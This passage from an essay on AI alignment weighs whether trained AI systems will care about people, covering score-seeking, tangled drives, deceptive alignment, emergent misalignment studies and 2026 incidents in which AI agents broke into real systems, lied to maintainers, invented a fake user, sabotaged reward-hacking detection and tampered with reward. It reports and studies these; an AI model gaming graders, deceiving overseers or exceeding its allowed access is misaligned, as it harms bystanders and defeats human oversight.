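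There are then two objectives: the one that training scores and the one the system uses in its own search. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent trying to reach red things would earn the same score there as one trying to reach doors. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent trying to reach red things would use all its planning skill to reach the red objects instead of the doors. Unlike a habit, which tends to break down when circumstances change, a planner finds new routes to the same goal.

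The paper also described *deceptive alignment*, in which a system that understands it is in training might score well on purpose so that training won't change its goal. The system would need a goal that extends beyond the training period, and reinforcement learning on short tasks may or may not produce one.

This was theory in 2019, but language models now write out and compare plans before they act, so learned search of some kind plainly exists. It is much less clear that one fixed objective governs that search across tasks. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Hubinger, now at Anthropic, considers most current language models fairly well aligned. Given a choice between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would, Hubinger would find it a close call and probably pick Claude. Hubinger is still very worried about future models.

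### A tangle of drives

Researchers who accept that trained systems will not learn the intended goal disagree about what goals they will have instead. Yudkowsky and Soares, reasoning from evolution, expect a jumble of drives that happened to earn reward. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a squirrel could in principle store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and reproduce, but it would need concepts of winter, hunger and mating, and a brain able to connect them. An urge to bury nuts required none of that, so the urge evolved first. The resulting behaviour can be crude. In a few studies, squirrels left more than 70 per cent of their nuts unrecovered. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but they ignored visible leaks that experimenters had made silent.

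People's liking for sugar arose in a similar way. Human ancestors had to eat before they could understand nutrition, and it was easier for evolution to attach pleasure to a sweet taste than to a concept of healthy food. Sweetness was a good guide to nutrition until people could manufacture sweets. Yudkowsky and Soares think training likewise favours whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour at the time, and that a superintelligence would probably pass through a squirrel-like stage and keep the resulting jumble of drives. On this view, the assistant would have an urge to flatter, perhaps another to produce tidy lists, and many unnamed others, rather than a desire to help or to win approval as such.

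Some of these urges would involve people, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect them to include concern for how people fare. They explain why in *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the companion. Early humans needed to predict one another, and each had a brain much like the brains it was trying to predict, so evolution could reuse that brain as a model. This modeling wasn't fully separated from a person's own feelings, which is why people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe. An AI doesn't start with a human-like brain, so it has to learn about people as things unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares think universal kindness is much more likely to be found in an alien society than to appear spontaneously in an AI.

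The comparison with evolution can also support the more hopeful conclusion that an unintended drive can be a kind one. Natural selection rewarded only the spread of genes, yet it produced people who send money to strangers they will never meet. Yudkowsky and Soares agree and call this kindness a glorious accident. But their account of how kindness arose in primates doesn't rule out other routes to it, and an AI that learns by predicting what people write has a source of information about human feeling that nonhuman animals lack.

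### Learning to pursue the score

Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano put more weight on a simpler outcome, in which the system learns to pursue the score itself. Cotra's *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover* (2022) imagines a company that uses human ratings to train one very capable model on a wide range of tasks. Such a model would come to understand how its training works and what its raters tend to get wrong. Honest effort would usually earn a good score, but doing whatever earns the best score would work at least as well everywhere and better wherever the raters err. Cotra called this "playing the training game". The same policy also applies to every task, whereas a mix of drives needs a different drive for each kind of situation.

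Christiano gave a similar reason in Toronto in November 2026. Field reports that he and Hinton argued that training gives AI an incentive to get a high score rather than teaching it to help people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example came from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainers stood in its way, it lied to them, invented a second user to vouch for the code, and broke into a maintainer's email.

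In the first lecture, quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. In the interview with Patel, Christiano put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers take no precautions that slow them down. Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year if there is no slowdown.

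The figures for the next year imply a bleak view of alignment. If nearly all the risk comes from superintelligence, a total risk above 10 per cent and a one-third chance of building it imply a more than 30 per cent chance that a superintelligence built that year would take over. This estimate reflects both premise 3 and Christiano's worries that laboratories couldn't protect a powerful model from theft while they delayed its release, and that their risk assessments wouldn't detect trouble in time. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016.

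Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that when Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, he wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

A score-seeker would care about people only as a source of scores. It would treat them well while they controlled the grading and could spot bad work. simonskade lists what it might do with enough power: seize the reward signal, force people to give it high scores, or create human-like creatures to do so. The last two would keep people or human-like creatures around, but not for their own sake. Christiano's forecast is also less absolute than MIRI's. In the Toronto lecture, Christiano called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, and considered the loss of human self-determination a disaster even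 if they survived.

Both predictions lead to indifference, but it would show differently in each. A score-seeker's conduct depends on the grading, so better grading should improve that conduct at once, and developers could predict what the system would do if the grading stopped. A system with a tangle of drives might behave well without supervision for years, then do something bizarre when a situation triggered the wrong drive.

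Recent incidents don't clearly favour either explanation. The Claude agent in Christiano's example may have wanted a high score, or it may have had a strong drive to finish its task. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Großmann quotes one agent's reasoning that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The agent understood the intended goal and set it aside, so misunderstanding doesn't explain its behaviour. But an agent that only wanted a high score might have cited the score, and going along with its peers looks more like a habit it had picked up somewhere. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) likewise describes models that ignored instructions while mentioning them in their written reasoning.

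### Does a system want its reward?

The researcher Alex Turner argued against the score-seeking prediction in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). In most reinforcement learning, reward is a number the training procedure uses to adjust the network, and the network may never observe it. Turner described reward as a chisel that shapes the system's thinking, whereas people easily picture it as a treat that the system enjoys and therefore wants more of.

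Someone might train a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button each time it succeeds. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins while it works, so the button strengthens the computations that deal with them. The robot has never pressed the button itself, so training has never strengthened a tendency to press it. Turner also pointed out that people know certain drugs would stimulate their brains' reward circuits intensely, and most choose not to take them, partly because they don't want to become someone who cares only about the drug.

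This refutes the idea that every system trained on reward must want reward, but Turner did not claim that none could. The robot doesn't come to want the button because it knows nothing about it. A language model's pretraining data includes text about reinforcement learning, reward models and graders, and the model can recognise that it is probably being graded. If thinking about the grader leads to answers that score higher, reward reinforces that kind of thinking too. This argument holds only if such thoughts occur during training and improve the score, which experiments can test.

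Turner's account also suggests remedies, because it implies that a system's thoughts during training matter. simonskade mentions keeping the system ignorant of reward and of how developers train AI, or teaching it good values early and stopping before it learns to value reward directly. The first is hard to do if the system is trained on most of the internet.

### Does training resemble evolution?

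Quintin Pope's *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) argues that evolution and AI training work at different levels. Evolution changes genes, which can't write a finished set of values into a brain. Genes specify a learning system and some crude reward circuits, and each person then acquires values through a lifetime of experience. Developers, by contrast, adjust the trained network directly, as if they could reach into an adult brain after every action. Human learning within a lifetime is a closer parallel to AI training, and people often come to want the things their experience has rewarded.

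Pope explained the taste for sugar differently in another essay that year. Yudkowsky had used ice cream as an example of a goal that went astray once people left the environment that shaped them. Pope argued that ancient humans had no desire for ice cream, and that modern people want it because they have eaten it and their brains rewarded them for doing so. On this reading, a learning system was rewarded for the wrong thing, and the mundane lesson for developers is that they shouldn't reward an AI for bad behaviour.

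They do, however, reward it for bad behaviour whenever a rater prefers a flattering falsehood or a test passes a solution that cheats. On Pope's reading, premise 3 therefore depends on premise 1, and developers who improve their ratings and tests have more reason for hope than Yudkowsky and Soares allow. CoinRun limits that hope, because the reward there was correct every time and the agent still learned the wrong goal.

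The companion to the book gives another answer, predicting that any method of growing a superintelligence will run into complications, including methods with no parallel in biology. That protects the conclusion from Pope's objection, but it makes evolution an illustration of the conclusion rather than evidence for it. Evolution does prove that a process can select hard for one thing and produce minds that want other things. But it is a single case that differs from AI training in most of its details, so it is a poor guide to how often that will happen or how strange the results will be.

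### Counting possible goals

Another argument for premise 3 is based on the number of possible goals rather than on a comparison with biology. A vast number of goals would lead a capable system to behave well in training, and very few of them involve people's welfare, so a system that behaves well in training probably has a goal that doesn't. Carlsmith examined an argument of this kind in a 2023 report on AIs that fake good behaviour.

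Nora Belrose and Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose a network has learned to sort its training pictures perfectly into ten categories, and someone shows it 100 new pictures. There are 10^100 ways to label them, all compatible with its perfect training record, and only one is entirely correct. If every labelling were equally likely, the network would have almost no chance of doing much better than guesswork. Real networks label most new pictures correctly, because training strongly favours some solutions over others. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting possible goals is equally uninformative. They also doubted that a network contains a separate slot that training could fill with one goal or another.

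They are right that a bare count shows nothing. Hubinger responded that nobody should count solutions as equally likely. Simple solutions correspond to far more settings of a network's parameters than complicated ones do, and a count that allows for this correctly predicts that networks will learn. But the argument then depends on the unintended goals being simple, which has to be shown for particular goals and doesn't follow from how many there are.

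The success of neural networks on new pictures doesn't prove the optimists right either, because the new pictures in such tests resemble the training pictures. The CoinRun agent also did very well on new levels, as long as the coin lay at the end. An approval-seeking assistant would pass any number of new tests drawn from the same raters and the same kinds of request. Belrose and Pope's example shows that training finds solutions that carry over to similar cases, and both helpfulness and approval-seeking do that.

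### Predicting goals from what training selects

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the rival predictions into one framework in *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations* (2025). They argue that a motivation gains influence over a system if it causes behaviour that leads training, or the developers' choice of which model to release, to preserve that motivation. To predict what an AI will want, they ask which motivations would survive this process and how easily each would arise.

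Researchers found three kinds of motivation that could earn the highest possible score: seeking the score or some other sign of success in selection, scheming for a hidden long-term goal, and a mix of drives that happens to fit the training perfectly. A system that pursues the intended goal usually scores slightly lower, because the reward contains mistakes.

| Learned goal | Why it does well in training | What it does when nobody can grade it |
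|---|---|---|
| Be helpful | Helping usually pleases raters | Goes on helping |
| Get a high score | It aims at the score directly | Stops trying, or takes control of the grading |
| Hidden long-term goal | High scores protect the goal from further training | Pursues the hidden goal |
| Tangle of drives | Each drive earned reward somewhere | Follows whichever drives the situation sets off |

The model explains why the dispute has lasted so long. The three top-scoring motivations produce the same behaviour wherever selection operates, so selection can't favour one over the others. Which one a network ends up with therefore depends on how easily it acquires each. Ease of acquisition also gives the intended goal its best chance, because training doesn't continue until it finds the perfect scorer. In the earlier calculation, helpfulness stayed ahead at moderate selection pressure despite its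 lower score.

A test has to use a situation in which the candidates would act differently. The coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues comes fairly close, since their model largely stopped cheating when cheating was no longer rewarded and quickly resumed when it was rewarded again. A score-seeker would behave this way, but so could a model with a cheating habit that training had weakened and then revived.

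A sharper test would change only what the model believes about the grading, not its parameters. Researchers could give it a task in which the user asks for an answer without a particular useless phrase, and tell it that the grader gives full marks to any answer containing that phrase. A model that seeks high scores would include the phrase the first time it was told the rule. A helpful model would leave it out, and so would a model with a mix of drives, unless one of those drives happened to respond to mentions of marks. If a model included the phrase only when it believed the grading was real, that would be strong evidence that it was pursuing the score.

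## Whether training on human writing makes AI care about people

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned from human writing what people mean by honesty, cruelty and help. This is the strongest reason to doubt premise 3. If training builds goals out of concepts the model already has, "be honest with the user" should be one of the easier goals to build.

Carlsmith uses this point against the idea that AIs will end up with a mix of alien drives. Models need concepts such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early, whereas natural selection couldn't give people a desire to spread their genes, because nobody had that concept until recently. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand a concept without caring about it, and claims only that a concept available this early is more likely to end up shaping the system's motives.

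Carlsmith also points out that fairly basic training on human ratings has produced decent assistants, whose good behaviour carries over reasonably well to situations unlike their training. On this view, a model doesn't have to work like a human mind to behave well. Image classifiers, for example, can be reliable enough to use even though they make some mistakes that no person would make. Researchers do often find features inside language models that people can recognise, though Carlsmith notes that researchers tend to look for and report features they understand.

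Even models' bad behaviour has mostly looked familiar. In tests, they have deceived people and resisted being shut down, but usually to finish a task, to protect a value such as harmlessness or to play a character that the prompt suggested. When Carlsmith wrote the essay in November 2025, shortly before joining Anthropic, no especially worrying case had involved a goal that seemed truly strange. Carlsmith still found some models' written reasoning creepy, and thought it quite plausible that a full understanding of current systems would reveal alien motives.

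### Whether good behaviour counts as evidence

In *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) complains that pessimists often count AI misbehavior as evidence for their view but overlook its absence. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users and declared its love for a journalist. Many people took this as a sign that alignment is hard. Carlsmith replies that anyone who learned something from Sydney should also learn something from the lack of similar cases since.

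Probability theory supports this. Suppose the chance of such a failure in a given year is 80 per cent if alignment is hard and 40 per cent if it is easy. A failure then doubles the odds that alignment is hard. A year without one cuts the odds to a third of their original value, because the chance of no failure is 20 per cent if alignment is hard and 60 per cent if it is easy.

Good behaviour can be weaker evidence than bad behaviour, though. Suppose the chance of a failure in a given year is 5 per cent if the pessimists are right and 1 per cent if the optimists are. A failure would then multiply the odds that the pessimists are right by five, while a year without one would lower those odds by only about 4 per cent. A pessimist can therefore argue that good behaviour reveals little at present, because even a system that only wants approval behaves well while people can grade it. But this argument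 works only for kinds of failure that would be rare on either view. Flattery and cheating on tests are common, so a model that avoids them when they would be rewarded is real evidence for the optimists.

### Knowing what people value and valuing it

The usual reply to Carlsmith's argument, which is older than language models, is that an AI may know what people value without valuing it. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

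Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence with such a goal might fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered in 2006 that a machine so advanced would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not mistake tiny pictures for them. In *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011), Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard had confused being clever with caring about the right things. The machine would know that a molecular smiley face was not a happy person, but if its goal gave both the highest score, that knowledge would give it no reason to prefer the person.

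Hibbard's answer resembles Loosemore's objection to the dopamine-drip story, that a machine so bad at understanding instructions would have failed much simpler tests. Sotala accepts that objection in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, and it is a good argument about a system whose goal is to carry out instructions as people mean them. But Yudkowsky's smiley-face machine has no instruction to misunderstand. Its goal came from the training examples and stayed the same as its understanding improved.

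Language models change part of this dispute. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* described the real problem as one of communication, because no training data could fully specify a category such as "good". People who followed the debate still disagree about what this meant. One reading is that an AI would struggle to learn the category in time. Language models are evidence against that claim, since they apply words like "kind" and "unfair" to unfamiliar cases much as people do. Another reading is that the examples would not determine which goal the AI adopted, and that problem remains.

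In Hibbard's design, a crude classifier supplies the goal and understanding comes later. Developers now pretrain a network first, so by the time they give it goals, it can already tell a happy person from a picture of one. This removes one reason to expect crude goals, but it doesn't determine which of the network's many concepts the reward will reinforce. For example, a model learns both "what the user needs" and "what the user will approve of" from human writing, and the reward could reinforce either.

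People can also be socially skilled without caring about others. Sotala describes someone with strong psychopathic traits who believed until quite late in life that crying was a strategy for winning sympathy. This person was charming and socially successful, and learned otherwise only when a partner wept in their arms. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of pain and is unlikely to make that mistake, but the story shows how well someone can behave socially without feeling sympathy. Sotala also suggests that many people may behave decently mainly because others hold them to account. An AI that learned to behave decently for the same reason might stop once it had enough power.

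In *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page of the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such training makes an AI likelier to care about human concepts, but say that it doesn't help much. They compare it to hoping that a million monkeys at typewriters will produce the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typing errors corrected, instead of the works of Shakespeare. The odds are astronomically better, but there is still no realistic chance. They expect human concepts to get mixed up in the forces that drive an AI, perhaps leaving it with drives loosely related to love or friendship, but not with love or friendship as people mean them.

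The monkeys are a poor comparison, because random typing almost never produces anything close to *Hamlet*, while training produces models that behave roughly as their developers want in most conversations. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better example in chatbots that seem to work at keeping psychotic people psychotic. A model that encourages a delusion almost certainly has the concept of a delusion, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the encouragement. Their argument also concerns what would remain after an AI became far more intelligent and left its training environment, which today's conversations can't directly test.

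### What a model learns from being rewarded for cheating

Human writing describes torturers and swindlers as well as kind people, and a pretrained network can imitate any of them. Later training makes one sort of character the default, but a fairly small amount of further training can change that default. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

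This is *emergent misalignment*, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow fault. On eight selected questions, the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, and the original never did. In a comparison experiment, the training answers were the same, but the users asked for the insecure code for a computer security class. The broad bad behaviour didn't appear. A plausible explanation is that the first model learned what sort of assistant would secretly give people dangerous code, and began to act like that assistant in other situations too.

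Betley and colleagues chose the bad examples themselves, but in November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. They told a pretrained model about some ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used in production training and knew to be exploitable, without training it to do anything worse than cheat.

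The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to the coding tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included private reasoning in which it planned to look aligned while hiding other aims. It also cooperated with fictional criminals. The researchers had told the model about the loopholes in advance, so these rates don't show how often ordinary training produces the same result.

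### What safety training and permission change

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training, using human feedback on conversations. After that, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. Safety training on a wider variety of situations worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They mixed Betley's insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained two OpenAI models on the mixture. Then they asked the eight questions both plainly and with an instruction to format the answer as code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

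| Model | Insecure code in training (%) | Plain questions (%) | Answers in code format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

A developer who asked only the plain questions would have passed all four models. Misalignment also returned with the code format when training on insecure code was followed by training on up to 10,000 good conversations. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20 per cent that involved fish contained poison. The model's answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" were all harmless, but 8.7 per cent were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

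When MacDiarmid and colleagues changed a line in the training prompt to tell the model that reward hacking was acceptable, it still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This method, known as inoculation prompting, seems to change what the cheating implies, because an assistant that exploits a loophole with its user's permission is doing as it was asked rather than being dishonest.

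Anthropic has since used the method to train its own models. Dubiński and colleagues found that it too can leave hidden misalignment, because a prompt that resembles the permission can bring the bad behaviour back. Sometimes even a prompt with the opposite meaning brought it back. The problem shrank but didn't disappear when the model trained on answers it had written itself or on answers that included reasoning. Both conditions are closer to how developers train leading models.

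### Hostility or indifference

These experiments support part of Carlsmith's argument. Insecure code, praise for Nazis and bad medical advice have little in common except that people consider them all wrong. A model that is trained on the first and then produces the other two has human concepts of good and bad conduct that shape its behaviour. If the model knew these concepts but they didn't affect how it acted, narrow training on insecure code should have produced little except insecure code.

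But the same connection can spread bad behaviour as easily as good. In these experiments it produced a hostile character, not an indifferent one. Emergent misalignment is therefore a danger in its own right, but it is poor evidence that trained systems will leave people out of their goals, and the argument from indifference does not predict it.

Another explanation of the cheating is closer to indifference. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a model rewarded for shortcuts learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and then to satisfy the evaluator whenever that is easier. Such a model would behave badly when there was a score to win and normally otherwise, and it would need no ill will to do so.

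The permission experiment fits the first account better, since permission changes what cheating implies about the assistant but not what earns a high score. A later experiment fits the second account. Anthropic trained a model about as large as its Opus models on 80 production environments with known loopholes, to imitate a training run in which nobody had tried hard to prevent reward hacking. In simulated tests, the resulting model attacked outside computers to get an answer key, even after describing those computers as real. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The version before this training made no unauthorised attacks.

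When no obvious grader was present, however, the model seemed to behave well, and the researchers found no sign that it was motivated by self-preservation or by rewards beyond the current task. Its written reasoning focused on pleasing the grader and scoring well. This is close to the score-seeker that Cotra and Christiano described. The result shows that reinforcement learning can override whatever concern for people a model acquired earlier, at least where a score is at stake, and that ordinary behavioral tests can miss the change almost entirely.

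More careful training doesn't have to reduce an AI's concern for people. Anthropic checked its production training for a related fault, the habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The fault did not become more common as reinforcement learning progressed, and adding more training on good conduct made it less common. Developers therefore have some control over the outcome, though they may not notice when they have lost it.

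### The models that entered real systems

In 2026, several models caused real harm during tests. Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic later identified a fourth incident, and a search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

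All four incidents happened in exercises in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's computers. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is normal in such tests, and the prompts didn't specify which systems were off limits.

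Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept calling their surroundings a simulation. In September 2026, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and said it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It instead attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

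The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a public repository and used the resulting access to enter a real security company's database. Many signs had indicated that its surroundings were real, including genuine internet domains and a check against automated sign-ups that, it wrote, "smells like the REAL internet". One step later, it concluded that it was probably in a simulation. When outside security companies examined its software, it assumed they were actors in the exercise.

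Mythos 5 could recognise this evidence. Anthropic showed each piece separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so at only 1 per cent of its steps. Anthropic also paused the recorded run at various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers soon after it had committed to the harmful plan, but in almost none by the time it carried the plan out.

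The investigators then reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. When they strengthened the signs at the point of decision that the situation was real, the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. This is close to a direct test of indifference, because a system that gave much weight to people's welfare should become more reluctant as the chance of hurting someone increases.

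In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5 per cent chance that its target was real. If it had counted harm to a real company as 100 times as bad as failing the exercise, any chance above 1 per cent would have been a reason to stop. Asked why it was carrying on, it called the 5 per cent a lazy hedge and lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent at most. Across many such exchanges, the model withdrew its doubts 56 per cent of the time and stopped or reduced its activity only 7 per cent of the time.

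Yet whether the harm was real or simulated made some difference to the model's behaviour. When a line in its data stated that the system was live on the public internet, it never continued with its original approach, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to leave all other systems alone stopped it 90 per cent of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, and 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. Concern for people would explain why the model stopped, but so would a learned rule against attacking real systems, or an expectation of bad marks.

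The other models had somewhat different faults. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that it had permission because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It almost never questioned this assumption. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

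AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one test, so the model's behaviour there is harder to blame on a faulty connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations.

In its own four cases, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to coordinate with other agents or hide what had happened. This is evidence against a secret plan or hostility, and is what one would expect from a system that cares a great deal about finishing its task and too little about bystanders. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly,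 that their surroundings were simulated, so the result is hard to apply to the real world.

### Low risk from models with limited abilities

Baum argued in December 2026 that optimising for reward can teach a model to treat safety rules as obstacles. The incidents are consistent with that, although Anthropic could not trace them to a single cause in training. A model that treats safety rules this way may still pose little risk of catastrophe if it isn't capable enough to do great damage or to hide what it is doing.

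METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reached roughly this view of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low. The experiments by Dubiński and colleagues show why a developer would find this kind harder to rule out.

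Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in these models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

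METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or removed parts of it, but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments. The verdict doesn't depend on whether the models care about people, so it is not evidence that human writing has taught them to. It also gives no reassurance about a more capable model with the same motives.

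## Whether a capable AI must pursue distant outcomes

A more capable model with today's motives would be most dangerous if it acted on them over long periods. Carlsmith gives the example of a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Hacking into extra computers might help in principle, but there isn't time. To seek power in the way people fear, a system must make and carry out plans, including plans that take power from people. It must also care at least a little about what happens in the world as a result, over a period long enough to gain the power and use it.

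AI companies are already trying to build systems that plan well, because a good assistant or employee has to. The main doubts about Premise 4 are therefore whether such systems will care about distant results and whether that concern will outweigh everything else they care about.

### Where long-term goals could come from

A long-term goal might arise by accident. In a passage of their book that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that in a large mix of preferences "at least one is likely to be open-ended". The AI could always satisfy such a preference a little better with more matter and energy, so the mix as a whole would be open-ended too. If each preference independently had, for example, a 2 per cent chance of being open-ended, an AI with 100 preferences would have an 87 per cent chance of having at least one that is.

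This argument works only if the drives are numerous as well as strange. Carlsmith points out that a system could have odd motives without having many of them, as a pure score-seeker would. A system with an open-ended drive also won't necessarily pursue it by every available means, just as most people would always like more money but few rob banks to get it.

Developers might also give AI systems long-term goals on purpose, which is the possibility Carlsmith takes most seriously. Customers will want systems that can help a company grow over five years or manage a retirement fund, and that keep going when they meet obstacles. But hardly anyone needs a system that cares about the galaxy in a billion years, and much useful work, such as checking other AI systems for suspicious behaviour, takes little time.

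A system can also work on a long project without wanting the result for its own sake. A builder may spend a year on a client's house and stop when the client cancels, without minding that the house stays unfinished. Carlsmith thinks commercial demand favours systems like this builder, which pursue a distant result because they are instructed to. Different copies would receive different instructions, so they wouldn't all work towards one outcome. Still, five years is long enough for a fast system to gain power and use it, and Carlsmith accepts that at least some useful systems will have a reason to want more power than they should have.

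### What a money pump proves

Another reason to expect long-term goals comes from decision theory. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a diner who prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. The diner has a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. Someone then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and the onion for mushroom, free of charge. The diner accepts both offers and ends up with the original slice and a penny less.

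A money-pump argument, as in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), shows that people who break a supposed rule of rationality can be led to pay for something they could have kept for free, even if they foresee every choice. Coherence arguments extend this idea to AI. They hold that a very capable system wouldn't keep throwing away things it values, so it would come to act as though it gave every outcome a number and chose the action with the highest expected number. Many people then imagine a machine that maximizes one number forever.

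The pizza example does show that circular preferences can be costly, but Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that the next step fails. The theorem people usually cite, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, says that an agent's choices fit the maximising of expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
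- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it still does when each is mixed with the same chance of Z.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

The theorem alone doesn't show that an agent will lose money if it violates the conditions. That requires a separate money pump argument for each condition, and Thornley thinks the one for completeness doesn't work.

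Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. For many people it wouldn't, because the two things are too different to compare that finely. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. If she has the egg and the dollar, someone might try to exploit the gap by offering her the album for both, and then the egg alone for the album. If she accepts both trades, she has lost a dollar.

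She can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has traded the egg and the dollar for the album, she refuses to trade the album for the egg alone. She hasn't acted against any preference, since she never preferred the egg to the album. Nobody can drain her money through such trades, yet her preferences can't be represented by assigning a number to each outcome.

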